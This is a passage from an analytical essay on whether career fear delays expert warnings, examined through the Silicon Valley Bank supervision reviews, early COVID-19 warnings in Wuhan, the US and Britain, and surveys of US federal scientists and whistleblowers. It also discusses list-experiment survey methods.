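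Both explanations can be true. An examiner may be slow to recognize a danger and then slow to act on it because she thinks her superiors want more proof. But the explanations imply different remedies. If Barr is right, senior officials need to make clear that they will support examiners who act early on incomplete evidence. If the inspector general is right, that support won't help much unless examiners also get more expertise and a faster process for dealing with growing banks.

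Barr's account warrants caution. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that its review benefited from hindsight and that more time might have led to different conclusions. The review is more credible because the reviewers hadn't supervised the bank and had access to internal messages. But the staff they interviewed had an obvious reason to blame pressure from above, and Barr's conclusions supported his own case for tougher regulation.

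Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier internal review as rushed and limited in scope. In its first findings, in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Beim used very similar wording in 2009. But *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) explains that the September report assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. It therefore doesn't independently confirm them.

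The new review has critics too. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators said that Starling appeared to be closely connected to Randal Quarles, a former vice chair who designed the 2019 loosening of bank rules. Bowman had voted for those changes. A review that blames the Fed's culture and clears deregulation helps the people who supported deregulation, just as Barr's conclusions helped those who opposed it. These interests don't make either review wrong, but they are a good reason to give more weight to the findings the two reviews share.

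They agree that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Starling's second report, published on 30 November 2026, found that supervisors had known of major vulnerabilities for months and had done a lot of work without resolving the central problem of interest-rate risk, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). It described the Fed's difficulties as recurring and not limited to particular officials or policies.

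So the belief test is at least partly met for Silicon Valley Bank, although examiners can know that a bank has weaknesses without expecting it to fail. The planned downgrade suggests that by late 2022 examiners privately thought the bank deserved a worse rating than it had, which would meet the gap test. The cost test is unresolved, because Barr's interviewees described pressure but not a penalty. The comparison test doesn't help much either. California's state regulator supervised the bank jointly with the Fed and was no quicker to force changes, but it had worked on the same examinations and may have relied on the same judgements.

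Starling plans to publish its final report in early 2027. Its second report drew on interviews with current and former Fed officials, but a 2021 email in which a worried examiner doubted her superiors' support would be better evidence for the cost test than those interviews.

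## Early COVID-19 warnings in China, the United States and Britain

The first weeks of COVID-19 are better documented than most bank failures. Doctors sent time-stamped messages, the police put a reprimand in writing, and officials published case counts that anyone can compare with what hospital staff knew. The record is weakest on what senior officials in Wuhan and Beijing privately thought.

### The doctors in Wuhan

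In late December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan were treating patients with an unidentified pneumonia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, the respiratory specialist Zhang Jixian reported three cases in one family to her superiors on 27 December, because relatives who fall ill together probably have an infectious disease. Her hospital told the district's disease-control centre, and the report's chronology mentions no reprimand for her.

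Three days later Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, read a laboratory report that a patient had SARS, the coronavirus disease that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. The patient actually had a new virus related to the one that causes SARS. Ai phoned two hospital departments and told the director of a third in person. She then circled the result in red and sent a picture of it to a former classmate and some colleagues. Within two hours it had reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital who didn't know her, and he sent it to his own classmates.

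On 1 January, Wuhan police announced that they had "dealt with" eight people for spreading rumours, and national news outlets reported it. A senior hospital official summoned Ai the next morning. In *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, ChinaTalk's translation of an interview she gave in March, she describes the meeting as the harshest reprimand of her career. The official accused her of stirring up trouble and made her tell more than 200 staff, one by one, to say nothing about the disease, even to their husbands. She obeyed, and didn't tell her own husband about the reprimand until 20 January.

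Ai's case passes the belief, gap and cost tests. Her message of 30 December shows that she was alarmed, while on 5 January the city's health commission was still telling the public that it had no clear evidence of spread between people. The reprimand was a penalty, and she stopped speaking after it. But she was obeying an order rather than censoring herself, and she feared more than losing her job. She told the official to hurry up and take her to jail, and that night she asked her husband to bring up their baby well if anything happened to her.

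Li's case is more famous but explains less about why warnings were late. Police summoned him on 3 January and made him sign a letter stating that he had made false statements and severely disturbed social order. He had already warned his classmates by then, so the reprimand can't explain his actions in December. It may well have discouraged other doctors. He entered hospital with the virus on 12 January and died on 7 February, aged 33.

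China Daily reported that an official investigation in March found Li had been neither fined nor detained, and that the police revoked the letter and apologised. According to Taiwan News, a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition. The China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) points out that the investigators called the police's conduct improper but did not pursue the question further.

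### A reporting system that hospitals didn't use

After SARS, China gave hospitals an online network for reporting infectious diseases, designed to stop local politics from delaying news of an outbreak. Once a hospital entered a case, disease-control staff at every level could see it, according to Echowall. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang 2026) describes a national exercise in July 2019 that rehearsed the arrival of a novel coronavirus. Gao Fu, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), had said in spring 2019 that he was very confident SARS-like events would not recur, but he learned of the Wuhan outbreak from social media on 30 December 2019.

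According to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, hospitals had fallen into the habit of checking with local health officials before reporting troublesome infections, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. Disease-control offices in Wuhan had counted 25 cases by 30 December, but nobody entered any in the national system until 3 January. That day, a district official told one hospital to report cases only after superiors had notified it. Some doctors also said they hadn't known how to enter a disease that wasn't on the standard list, although the system had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause.

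The same system had worked a few weeks earlier, in November 2019, when China CDC alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. Officials there presumably cared about their careers too, but plague is a familiar disease with a clear diagnosis, so they had less room to decide that a case didn't count.

Some people in Wuhan seem to have been sincerely mistaken. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, said that local leaders assumed the outbreak would fade like earlier clusters of bird flu. According to Good Authority, a joint investigation by Wuhan and Hubei province concluded on 30 December that there were no clusters of cases, even though it had found a family with several infected members. Yang argues that officials and experts had plenty of data by New Year's Eve but paid too much attention to animals at the Huanan seafood market and too little to possible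 spread between people. For these officials, the belief test fails or gives no clear answer.

From 3 January, Wuhan's health commission used a case definition that counted a patient as part of the outbreak only if that person, or another patient they had been close to, had visited the market. Someone infected by a stranger on a bus was not counted. The official figures could therefore hardly have shown that the virus was spreading through the city, whether the officials who wrote the rule meant to hide the spread or believed the market was the source.

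The timing of the official counts is harder to explain innocently.

| Date in January 2020 | Political event in Wuhan | Total cases announced by the city |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 44 |
| 5 | None | 59 |
| 6–10 | City legislature in session | No updates |
| 11 | None | 41 |
| 12–16 | Provincial legislature in session | 41 |
| 17 | Provincial session closes | 45 |
| 19 | None | 62 |
| 20 | National experts confirm spread between people | 198 |

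The fall from 59 to 41 cases might partly reflect testing, because by 10 January laboratories had kits to distinguish the new virus from other causes of pneumonia. But testing wouldn't explain why the commission published nothing during one political meeting and found no new cases until the end of the next. The most natural explanation is that somebody didn't want bad news while the city's and the province's leaders were in the public eye. Nobody has produced an order to withhold it, and we can't tell from the figures whether junior staff were obeying one or guessing what their superiors wanted.

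Later studies estimated far more infections than officials had reported. One found that more than 5,500 of Hubei's confirmed patients might have fallen ill before 20 January, when the province had reported 270 cases, according to Sixth Tone's *105 People Were Infected With COVID-19 by Dec. 31, Study Says*. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* cites a model that put the number of infected people in Wuhan at 1,723 by 12 January, against an official figure of 41, and treats the difference as concealment. Officials probably didn't know about much of the difference, because many of those people had not yet seen a doctor and there was no test for most of that time. These studies compare the published counts with estimates of the true number, not with what officials believed, which is the comparison the gap test requires.

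### Who could announce an outbreak

On 27 January, Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted on national television that the city had not disclosed information in time. He said the law on infectious diseases had prevented the city from releasing it without permission from higher authorities. The law did give the power to announce epidemics to the national health authorities, who could authorise provinces, but not cities, to make announcements.

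Zhou's defence is partly convincing. National officials have said they ordered Wuhan to make its first announcement on 31 December, which suggests the city did wait for permission. On 3 January, the National Health Commission reportedly banned institutions from publishing anything about the disease and told laboratories to hand over their samples or destroy them. The rules about samples may have had a safety purpose, but the ban on publishing was a political order. But the city was allowed to publish case counts, and nothing in the law required it to stop for a legislative session.

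Yong-zhen Zhang, a professor in Shanghai, tested the ban. His team sequenced the virus on 5 January and reported it to the authorities. On 11 January a colleague in Australia put the sequence online, which let laboratories everywhere start designing tests. The next day Shanghai's health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". They gave no reason, so the closure suggests a penalty but doesn't prove one.

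People outside Wuhan's hierarchy were often quicker to worry. Yang writes that experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognised the risk of human-to-human spread relatively early. Taiwan's health authorities emailed the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 December to ask about the cases, and mentioned that patients were in isolation. They later said they chose those words so that professionals would see a real possibility of spread between people. Although they had nothing to fear from Wuhan's leaders, they hinted at the danger instead of stating it.

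When experts from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao visited Wuhan on 13 January, a national health official told them that limited human-to-human transmission "cannot be excluded". One of the Taiwanese visitors took that to mean it was certainly happening. Officials in Wuhan told the public two days later that the risk of sustained transmission was low. A team led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, spent 19 January in the city. The next day he publicly confirmed that the virus was passing between people and had infected medical staff.

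The national government had sent Zhong, so his position didn't depend on anyone in Hubei. The comparison test therefore suggests that local incentives caused the delay, but Zhong also had evidence that officials had lacked at New Year. By 19 January, Thailand and Japan had found infected travellers from Wuhan, and one patient had infected 14 staff at a Wuhan hospital. A study cited in the New York Times article estimated that acting a week earlier, in mid-January, could have cut infections by two-thirds.

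### Promotion and the handling of outbreaks

Most studies linking Chinese officials' careers to their handling of COVID-19 are about lockdowns. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Career incentives of local leaders and crisis response* that most local leaders were reluctant to impose lockdowns at first because their promotion depended on strong economic figures. Gong, Yan and Zhao (2023) found in *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy* that leaders with stronger promotion incentives reacted more strongly to new cases under the later zero-Covid policy, when China tried to stamp out every outbreak.

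These findings fit together if leaders were responding to whatever their superiors punished. In January 2020, an official who disrupted a city over an outbreak that then faded could expect blame. In February, the Communist Party removed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei and the two heads of Hubei's health commission, and every other local leader could see that they might lose their own post over an uncontrolled outbreak. In the simple model of an expert's incentives, the blame for a miss rose relative to the blame for a false alarm, and ambitious officials went from too little caution to a great deal.

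Evidence in *Patronage, Risk, and Performance* (2023) suggests that local leaders imposed strict lockdowns to avoid the investigations that followed an outbreak, and that lockdowns were milder where the city's leader had ties to the provincial party secretary. Those leaders had someone to protect them, so they had less to fear, but they may also have had better information or more help from the province.

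There is less evidence on reporting itself. Huang, Huang and Wu (2023), in *Tenure of office, political rotation and the prevention and control*, found that cities whose leaders had been in office longer had lower diagnostic rates, but a low rate could just as easily mean fewer infections as fewer reports. Kofanov, Kozlov and colleagues (2022), in *Encouraged to Cheat?*, studied career concerns as a determinant of under-reporting, but in Russia and for deaths that had already happened. None of this evidence shows whether the most ambitious officials in Wuhan held back the most cases in January 2020, which would be difficult to find out because the outbreak was centred on one city.

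### When the World Health Organization raised the alarm

WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak on 31 December from ProMED, an American website that collects early reports of disease. WHO asked China to verify the reports and announced the cluster of cases on 4 January. On 14 January, WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, but Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that limited transmission was certainly possible. On 23 January, a committee of outside experts couldn't agree whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. It recommended doing so on 30 January, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one that day.

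The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events in 2021 at the request of WHO's member states, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting on 22 January. A declaration then would have come about eight days earlier. The panel was more critical of what followed, calling February a lost month because so many governments waited to see what would happen.

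WHO, a little like the IMF, depended on a member government for access and information. Tedros praised China's transparency in public while privately asking it to share samples of the virus. But caution meant to keep access is different from fear for one's own job, and nobody on the committee is known to have held back for career reasons. After 30 January, other governments could no longer say that local officials in Wuhan had kept the danger from them.

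### Three Americans and three different obstacles

President Trump's health secretary, Alex Azar, told him about the outbreak by telephone on 18 January. The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January and declared a public health emergency on 31 January. Trump reassured the public, writing on 24 January that it would "all work out well".

On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who ran the respiratory disease centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States. She asked Americans to prepare "in the expectation that this could be bad", as The Dispatch reported, and told families to expect disruption to work and child care. Her warning surprised the White House, according to The Washington Times (2020). According to later press accounts, Trump complained to Health Secretary Alex Azar about its effect on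 share prices. On 26 February, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response.

The effect on Messonnier's career is less clear. In June 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told Congress, "She has not been sidelined." The CDC did reassign her in April 2021, according to a Politico report cited in a letter from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021). By then more than a year had passed and Joe Biden was president, so the reassignment is unlikely to have been punishment for embarrassing Trump. Her case passes the belief test, and it passes the gap test if we compare her view with the president's. It is weak on the cost test, because she wasn't deterred and we can only guess whether her treatment deterred colleagues.

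Rick Bright ran the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the federal office that pays for the development of vaccines and drugs against health emergencies. He said in his complaint that political leaders in the health department had repeatedly criticised his efforts to invest early in vaccines, masks, respirators and swabs, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. On 20 April he was demoted to a job at the National Institutes of Health. Bright told investigators that this happened after he was reluctant to promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump favoured (Michigan Public, 2020).

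His lawyers said that the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that hears federal whistleblower complaints, wanted him reinstated while it investigated. The department settled in August 2021, and his lawyers said he would receive back pay and damages and had been "compensated to the fullest extent allowed by the law", according to Al Arabiya's *US settles scientist's whistleblower complaint about COVID-19 response* (2021). The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021) calls the settlement a good outcome but makes no finding that anyone retaliated. By then the department had new leaders, who had little reason to defend their predecessors' treatment of him.

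Bright probably comes closer to passing the cost test than anyone else in the United States. But the quarrel just before his transfer was about a drug, and it happened in April, when everyone knew about the pandemic. His early warnings were about supplies, and he kept making them despite the criticism. His penalty suggests what colleagues might have feared afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the country was short of masks in February.

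Helen Chu, an infectious disease researcher in Seattle, led a team that was already collecting nasal swabs from people with symptoms for a flu study, and she wanted to test the swabs for the coronavirus. Federal and state officials wouldn't approve this because her laboratory lacked the certification it needed to give patients results, the test had no federal authorisation, and the participants had agreed only to flu research. On 25 February, the same day as Messonnier's briefing, the team started testing anyway. It soon found the virus in a local teenager who hadn't travelled abroad, so the virus was probably already spreading in the area. Officials then told the team to stop.

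The editor of ChinaTalk found this story depressingly similar to Ai Fen's, since in both, somebody with useful evidence couldn't get the system to use it. But officials stopped Chu with rules meant to protect patients from unreliable tests and from research they hadn't agreed to. Her case passes the belief test but fails the cost test, because there is no sign that she or the regulators acted out of fear for their careers. A regulator might have worried about being blamed for waiving a rule, but a conscientious one could have refused because they believed in the rule. Protection from retaliation would not have got the swabs tested any sooner, though an emergency exemption might have.

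### British advisers and the tone of their advice

Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 said in its first report, published in 2024, that groupthink had often undermined scientific advice on preparedness and that advisers had too little freedom to express dissenting views. The IMF staff's objection that groupthink describes a failure as much as it explains one also applies here. Britain's plans were based on the expectation that the next pandemic would be influenza. Advisers who all shared that expectation may have agreed because they had the same training or because disagreement was unwelcome.

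In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* on government decisions, published in November 2025, the chair, Heather Hallett, summarised the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". She wrote that all four failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020, partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared. She also said that they worked under extreme pressure and at first without access to data.

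Those assurances matter because they would have made any warning seem less urgent. Officials might have given them to please ministers, but they might also have believed them, since an international index had ranked Britain second in the world for epidemic readiness in October 2019. The assurances don't pass the belief test without an earlier memo from someone who thought the plans were poor and was afraid to say so.

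On 21 February 2020 the British government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses left the official risk to the public at "moderate". John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who had joined by telephone and had trouble with the line, told the group afterwards that he thought it should be "high", and the minutes include his view. This passes the gap test in a small way, since at least one adviser was more worried than the published rating implied. The obvious causes were the bad telephone connection and an honest disagreement with colleagues. In June Edmunds said he wished the country had locked down earlier, but added that very poor data in early March would have made this very hard.

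Advisers also worked under a convention that scientists set out the evidence and ministers choose the policy. Neil Ferguson, who led one of the main modelling teams, told the inquiry that he had sometimes stepped outside that role to get people to focus on what was coming. An adviser who believes that ministers are moving too slowly may hold back because he thinks it isn't his place to push them. That isn't a career concern, although anyone who breaks the convention may suffer for it. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, has said that senior officials told him off in mid-March for arguing for a lockdown.

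Vallance's telling-off is the best British evidence that speaking up could hurt an adviser's career, but it was mild. It came after he had spoken, he kept his post, and he became science minister in 2024. Still, a less senior adviser who heard about it might have decided to keep quiet.

Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, recalled in his *Pandemic Diaries* (2022) that in January 2020 advisers gave him a worst case of 820,000 deaths in Britain. He put the book together afterwards, when it suited him to appear alert, so an official note of the meeting would be better evidence. If he is right, the warning had reached the cabinet about seven weeks before the lockdown. But a "reasonable worst case", as planners call it, is easy to discount if nobody says how likely it is.

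The British government advised people to avoid contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry relied on modelling which showed that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate measures the effect of a week's delay in acting. The government already knew by mid-March that the virus was dangerous, so the estimate can't be used to judge how much blunter advice in February would have achieved.

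### Acting on a small chance

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that it is wrong to sort beliefs from February 2020 into alarming or not, as the tests so far have done. He thought the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict, and that experts and journalists went wrong by treating "probably not" as a reason to do nothing.

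Alexander's main evidence was a forecast from "superforecasters", whom Philip Tetlock had picked for their accuracy. On 20 February they gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, and it did. Share prices had also reached a record that month. Forecasters and investors gain by being right and don't have to worry about upsetting a health minister, so they had little reason to hide a gloomy forecast. On the comparison test, they are good evidence that honest uncertainty was widespread.

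Alexander then asked journalists what probability of a disaster they had in mind when they wrote that the coronavirus wouldn't be one. If it was 10%, he said, the headline should have reported a 10% chance of a pandemic that would devastate the economy and kill hundreds of thousands of people. One journalist, writing for UnHerd, said the argument had made him think about his own work.

The arithmetic is the same as for Ines's dams. Suppose that extra masks and tests cost $5 billion and would avert $500 billion of losses in a pandemic. They are worth buying at any probability above 1%, so even the superforecasters' 3% was enough. If closing schools and offices costs $100 billion and would avert the same losses, the probability has to be above 20%. Alexander thought that quarantines and social distancing would have been worthwhile at 10 or 20%. Whether he was right depends on how much they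 cost and how well they work. His argument is strongest for cheap preparations, which the United States and Britain most obviously lacked.

Alexander blamed people's delay on a habit of treating a claim as false until somebody proves it. His example was the CDC's advice against masks. He found that officials had given the same advice for about ten years, through SARS and swine flu, which counted against his earlier suspicion that they were lying to save masks for hospitals. They seem to have followed the medical rule of assuming that a treatment doesn't work until good trials show that it does. Alexander considers this rule reasonable in ordinary medicine, where quacks are common and plausible treatments have killed people, but bad when a pandemic may be weeks away.

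An expert who follows that rule will say much the same thing as one who fears raising a false alarm. Suppose two officials each think there is a 10% chance of disaster, and both announce that there is "no evidence" of a serious threat. One believes scientists should speak only when they have proof, while the other expects trouble from the minister if nothing happens. Both pass the gap test, but only the second passes the cost test. Nobody has found a record of the probabilities officials privately held in February 2020, so Alexander's 10% is a guess about what they thought.

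He himself had no boss who would punish him for a false alarm, and he had started preparing half-heartedly in mid-February. Yet he did not advise his readers to prepare until early March, and he never published a forecast of a terrible pandemic. He took this as a sign that prediction was hard. It also shows that someone can be privately uneasy and publicly quiet for weeks without any career reason, so an official who did the same was not necessarily afraid.

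Anyone who warns about a risk with a 10% chance of happening will usually appear to have been wrong. Alexander praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for urging people to prepare in February 2020, and noted that she had written a similar warning about Ebola in 2014. She had quoted a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. He didn't count this as a failure, because her point had been that it might happen. An official with the same record would have been treated more harshly, as were the people behind the 1976 swine flu vaccinations in the United States.

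Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, gave such a warning without exaggerating. She wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and she advised readers to stock up on essentials. Vox had told its readers on Twitter that there would be no deadly pandemic. Both statements came from the same newsroom, so the employer's incentives can't fully explain why only Piper's acknowledged uncertainty and included advice on how to prepare.

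## Staff surveys and whistleblower records

We know about the doctors in Wuhan and the examiners at the New York Fed because something went wrong and people investigated. Researchers can survey people in similar jobs in ordinary years to estimate how many keep quiet out of fear. Whistleblower records cover far fewer people, but they show what happened to some of those who spoke up.

### Surveys of US government scientists

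The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns against political interference in science, has surveyed US federal scientists ten times since the mid-2000s. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) analyses the survey of February and March 2018, which went to 63,248 email addresses at 16 agencies and received 4,211 replies (6.67%). The group's *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) reports the next survey, from September and October 2022, which went to 46,616 scientists at six agencies and received 1,828 replies (3.92%).

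The 2018 survey asked scientists whether they could "openly express any concerns about the mission-driven work of my agency" and do so "without fear of retaliation". At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 44% disagreed, up from 24% in an earlier survey. At the Fish and Wildlife Service, the share who disagreed rose from 29% in 2015 to 36%. But at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it fell from 36% in 2006 to 22%. Many FDA scientists praised their commissioner in written comments, so the head of an agency may matter as much as the president.

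Some respondents also agreed that they had "avoided working on climate change or using the phrase 'climate ..." even though nobody had explicitly told them to, which comes close to self-censorship. The share was 31% at the EPA, 26% at three Interior Department agencies, 16% at the weather and oceans agency NOAA and 5% at the CDC. The statement doesn't separate avoiding the work from avoiding the phrase. A scientist who drops a project reports nothing, but one who writes "longer droughts" instead of "climate change" may still report her whole finding.

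In 2022, 23% of respondents said they had avoided contentious topics or terms without being told to, and 21% feared repercussions for exercising their rights to advocacy and self-expression. Scientists generally felt freer to raise concerns than in 2018, but 26% said someone had asked them to leave politically contentious words out of their work. From 2018 to 2022, that share rose from 30% to 36% at the CDC and from 14% to 25% at the FDA, while it fell from 37% to 31% at the EPA. Fear of retaliation can therefore decline while instructions about wording continue, which a survey covering only one of them would not show.

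### Who didn't reply

About 400 of the scientists who received the 2022 survey said that they had censored themselves. The true share of recipients who had done so would be about 1% if none of the nonrespondents had, and about 97% if all of them had. Both extremes are implausible, but the replies are consistent with a share of 10% or 50%. Goldman and colleagues say that the 2018 results shouldn't be considered representative either.

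The direction of the error is hard even to guess, because scientists with a grievance, or who agree with the Union of Concerned Scientists, had more reason to reply, while frightened scientists had less. Goldman and colleagues report that officials at the EPA, the Fish and Wildlife Service and NOAA told some staff not to take the 2018 survey, although the leaders of the EPA and NOAA encouraged people to take it.

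Survey results probably depend heavily on the sponsor and the wording. In the EPA's own survey on scientific integrity, 88% of respondents said they would feel comfortable reporting allegations to supervisors. Someone can trust her supervisor and still fear the political appointees above him, so this result is compatible with the 44% who feared retaliation for voicing concerns. In the 2018 survey, about 65% of EPA respondents said their direct supervisor supported scientists who took defensible but contentious positions.

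Respondents may also doubt that a survey is anonymous. In 2018, each scientist received a personal access code by email. The researchers deleted identifying details once a survey was complete, but employees had to trust them to do this. Only 33 people used the alternatives, paper forms and telephone interviews. Most people who distrusted the online form probably didn't respond at all.

Even perfect answers about fear of retaliation wouldn't show whether scientists changed their assessments because of it, which is the most important question. Researchers would need a scientist's drafts, or a probability she recorded before anyone reviewed her work. The surveys are therefore evidence for the cost test, but only weak evidence for the gap test.

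### Reporting wrongdoing in the civil service

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against disciplinary action, has run surveys with much better response rates. According to its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 64% of the 20,851 employees who received the 1992 survey replied, as did 58% of the 71,970 who received the 2010 survey. In both surveys, the Board asked whether respondents had personally seen or obtained "direct evidence of one or more illegal or wasteful activities" in their agency in the previous 12 months. The share who said yes fell from 17.7% in 1992 to 11.1% in 2010.

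In both years, about a third of respondents who had reported wrongdoing and believed others knew they were the source also perceived reprisals or threats. These are perceptions, and some managers may have had other reasons for a bad review. In its report on the 1992 survey, the board said that the share claiming reprisal had already risen by then.

Few of these reports were early warnings. Of those who saw wrongdoing in 2010, 4.6% (about one in 200 of all respondents) said the most serious example was tolerating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Most of the others who saw wrongdoing described waste or rule-breaking. Someone who warns of a danger usually has only an argument, with no evidence as concrete as the money missing after a theft.

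Respondents said that saving lives would matter more to their decision to report than punishment or reward, and that whether the agency would act mattered more than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. This fits the evidence that people stay quiet when they expect reporting to change nothing. But respondents risk nothing by giving a noble answer to a survey, and people overstate their willingness to report in hypothetical scenarios.

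Some employees protect themselves by reporting anonymously. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that the share of whistleblowers who did this rose from about 24% in 1980 to 41% in 1983 at the same agencies. Employees may have become more afraid, or anonymous channels may have become easier to use.

The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) used a broader measure, the share of all employees who had experienced or observed retaliation for whistleblowing. That share was 8.1% in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021. If an agency punishes one person in front of 20 colleagues, 21 people can truthfully report it, so these figures describe how visible retaliation is rather than how often it happens.

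### The 2025 survey and its replacement

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran a yearly survey of the federal workforce for two decades, recently drawing about 500,000 replies, but cancelled the 2025 survey. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the civil service, ran its own version from 10 November to 19 December and received 11,083 replies. Only 22.5% of respondents were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution, compared with 71.9% in OPM's 2024 survey, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026).

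OPM's director, Scott Kupor, dismissed the results because only about 0.5% of the workforce had replied (FedManager, *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*). When the Partnership presented the survey to reporters, its chief executive, Max Stier, argued that the respondents couldn't be the most disgruntled employees, since most of those who left in 2025 had already gone (Washington Technology, *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores ‘layer cake of trauma’*, 2026). His argument isn't very convincing, because the unhappiest of those who stayed could still have been the most likely to answer.

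If confidence had stayed at 71.9% and the whole drop came from who chose to reply, employees without that confidence would have to have been almost nine times as likely to reply as those with it. That is possible in a survey that reached so few people, but it seems more likely that confidence fell, by an unknown amount. The Partnership weighted the answers to resemble the workforce, but its *Data Dashboard* still warns against comparing them directly with earlier official surveys.

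The Partnership also held focus groups, which it reports in *Federal Public Service in Peril*. A patent office employee describes colleagues who are scared to push back because they might lose their jobs, while a customs employee says that nothing happens when people report incidents. The 22.5% figure doesn't distinguish between this fear and the belief that reporting is futile.

OPM will no longer run the survey. A memo of 9 July 2026, *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, 2026), made each agency responsible for surveying its own staff. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026) reports that OPM proposed to cut the required questions from 16 to 10. It would keep the question on whether employees can "disclose a suspected violation of any law, rule or regulation" and do so "without fear of reprisal". But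 frightened employees may trust a survey run by their own agency less than one run from outside, and hide their fear. An agency could then get a better score because its employees are more afraid. The question also covers only violations, so it would miss an employee who worries about a danger that breaks no rule.

### Asking without making anyone confess

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true of her, but not which ones. This reduces the need for trust, because no respondent has to say whether the sensitive statement is true of her.

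Suppose researchers randomly split 1,000 analysts into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week" and "I changed offices last year". The second sees the same four plus "I have softened a finding because I feared for my career". Each analyst reports only how many statements are true, so the researchers can't tell from an answer of "two" whether that analyst has softened a finding. If the first group averages 1.80 true statements and the second 2.05, the researchers attribute the difference to the fifth statement, because the groups were assigned at random, and estimate that 25% of analysts have softened a finding out of fear for their careers.

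A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 37%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about three points. The list experiment would need roughly 21,000 people to match that. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that the bias in direct answers is usually smaller than ten points. A list experiment with 1,000 people would therefore often replace a small bias with a larger random error.

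The method would suit a very large survey better. With the 500,000 replies that OPM used to get, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. The harmless statements also need to be chosen carefully, because anyone for whom all five statements are true reveals this by answering "five". The method also does nothing about people who don't respond to the survey.

### Is the fear accurate?

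An employee can fear a penalty that nobody would impose. If so, better information might help more than better legal protection. Burgess (2025), in *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think*, argues that many American academics are in this position, using a 2024 survey by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. Of the academics surveyed, 27% said they censored themselves in their publications and 20% in their choice of research topics. Only 1.6% said they had been disciplined for their research, and in response to another question, 2.7% said they had been threatened with discipline.

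He also looked at the foundation's 2023 and 2024 records of attempts to punish academics for their speech, and found 48 academics who lost a job or a job offer. Thirteen had tenure, three were on the way to it, and 22 had temporary or part-time contracts. He concludes that a tenured professor at a large university runs little risk.

Burgess also argues that academic careers reward risk in the long run, because a few papers get most of the citations. Suppose a typical paper gets 10 citations, one at the 25th percentile gets 5, and one at the 75th gets 20. A researcher who can choose between a certain 10 and an even chance of 5 or 20 should take the gamble, which averages 12.5. Burgess adds that fear keeps others away from important questions, which leaves more credit for whoever tackles them.

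This argument has several problems. A researcher who needs at least 8 citations to renew her contract should take the certain 10, since the gamble gives her an even chance of losing her job. Burgess's examples of people who benefited from boldness include the psychologist Jordan Peterson and Katalin Karikó, whose work led to the mRNA vaccines, but they are famous because they succeeded. The rewards for an early warning about an unlikely harm also differ from those for a bold paper. Ines's warning of a 15% risk would usually be followed by no harm, and she couldn't turn it into a bestseller.

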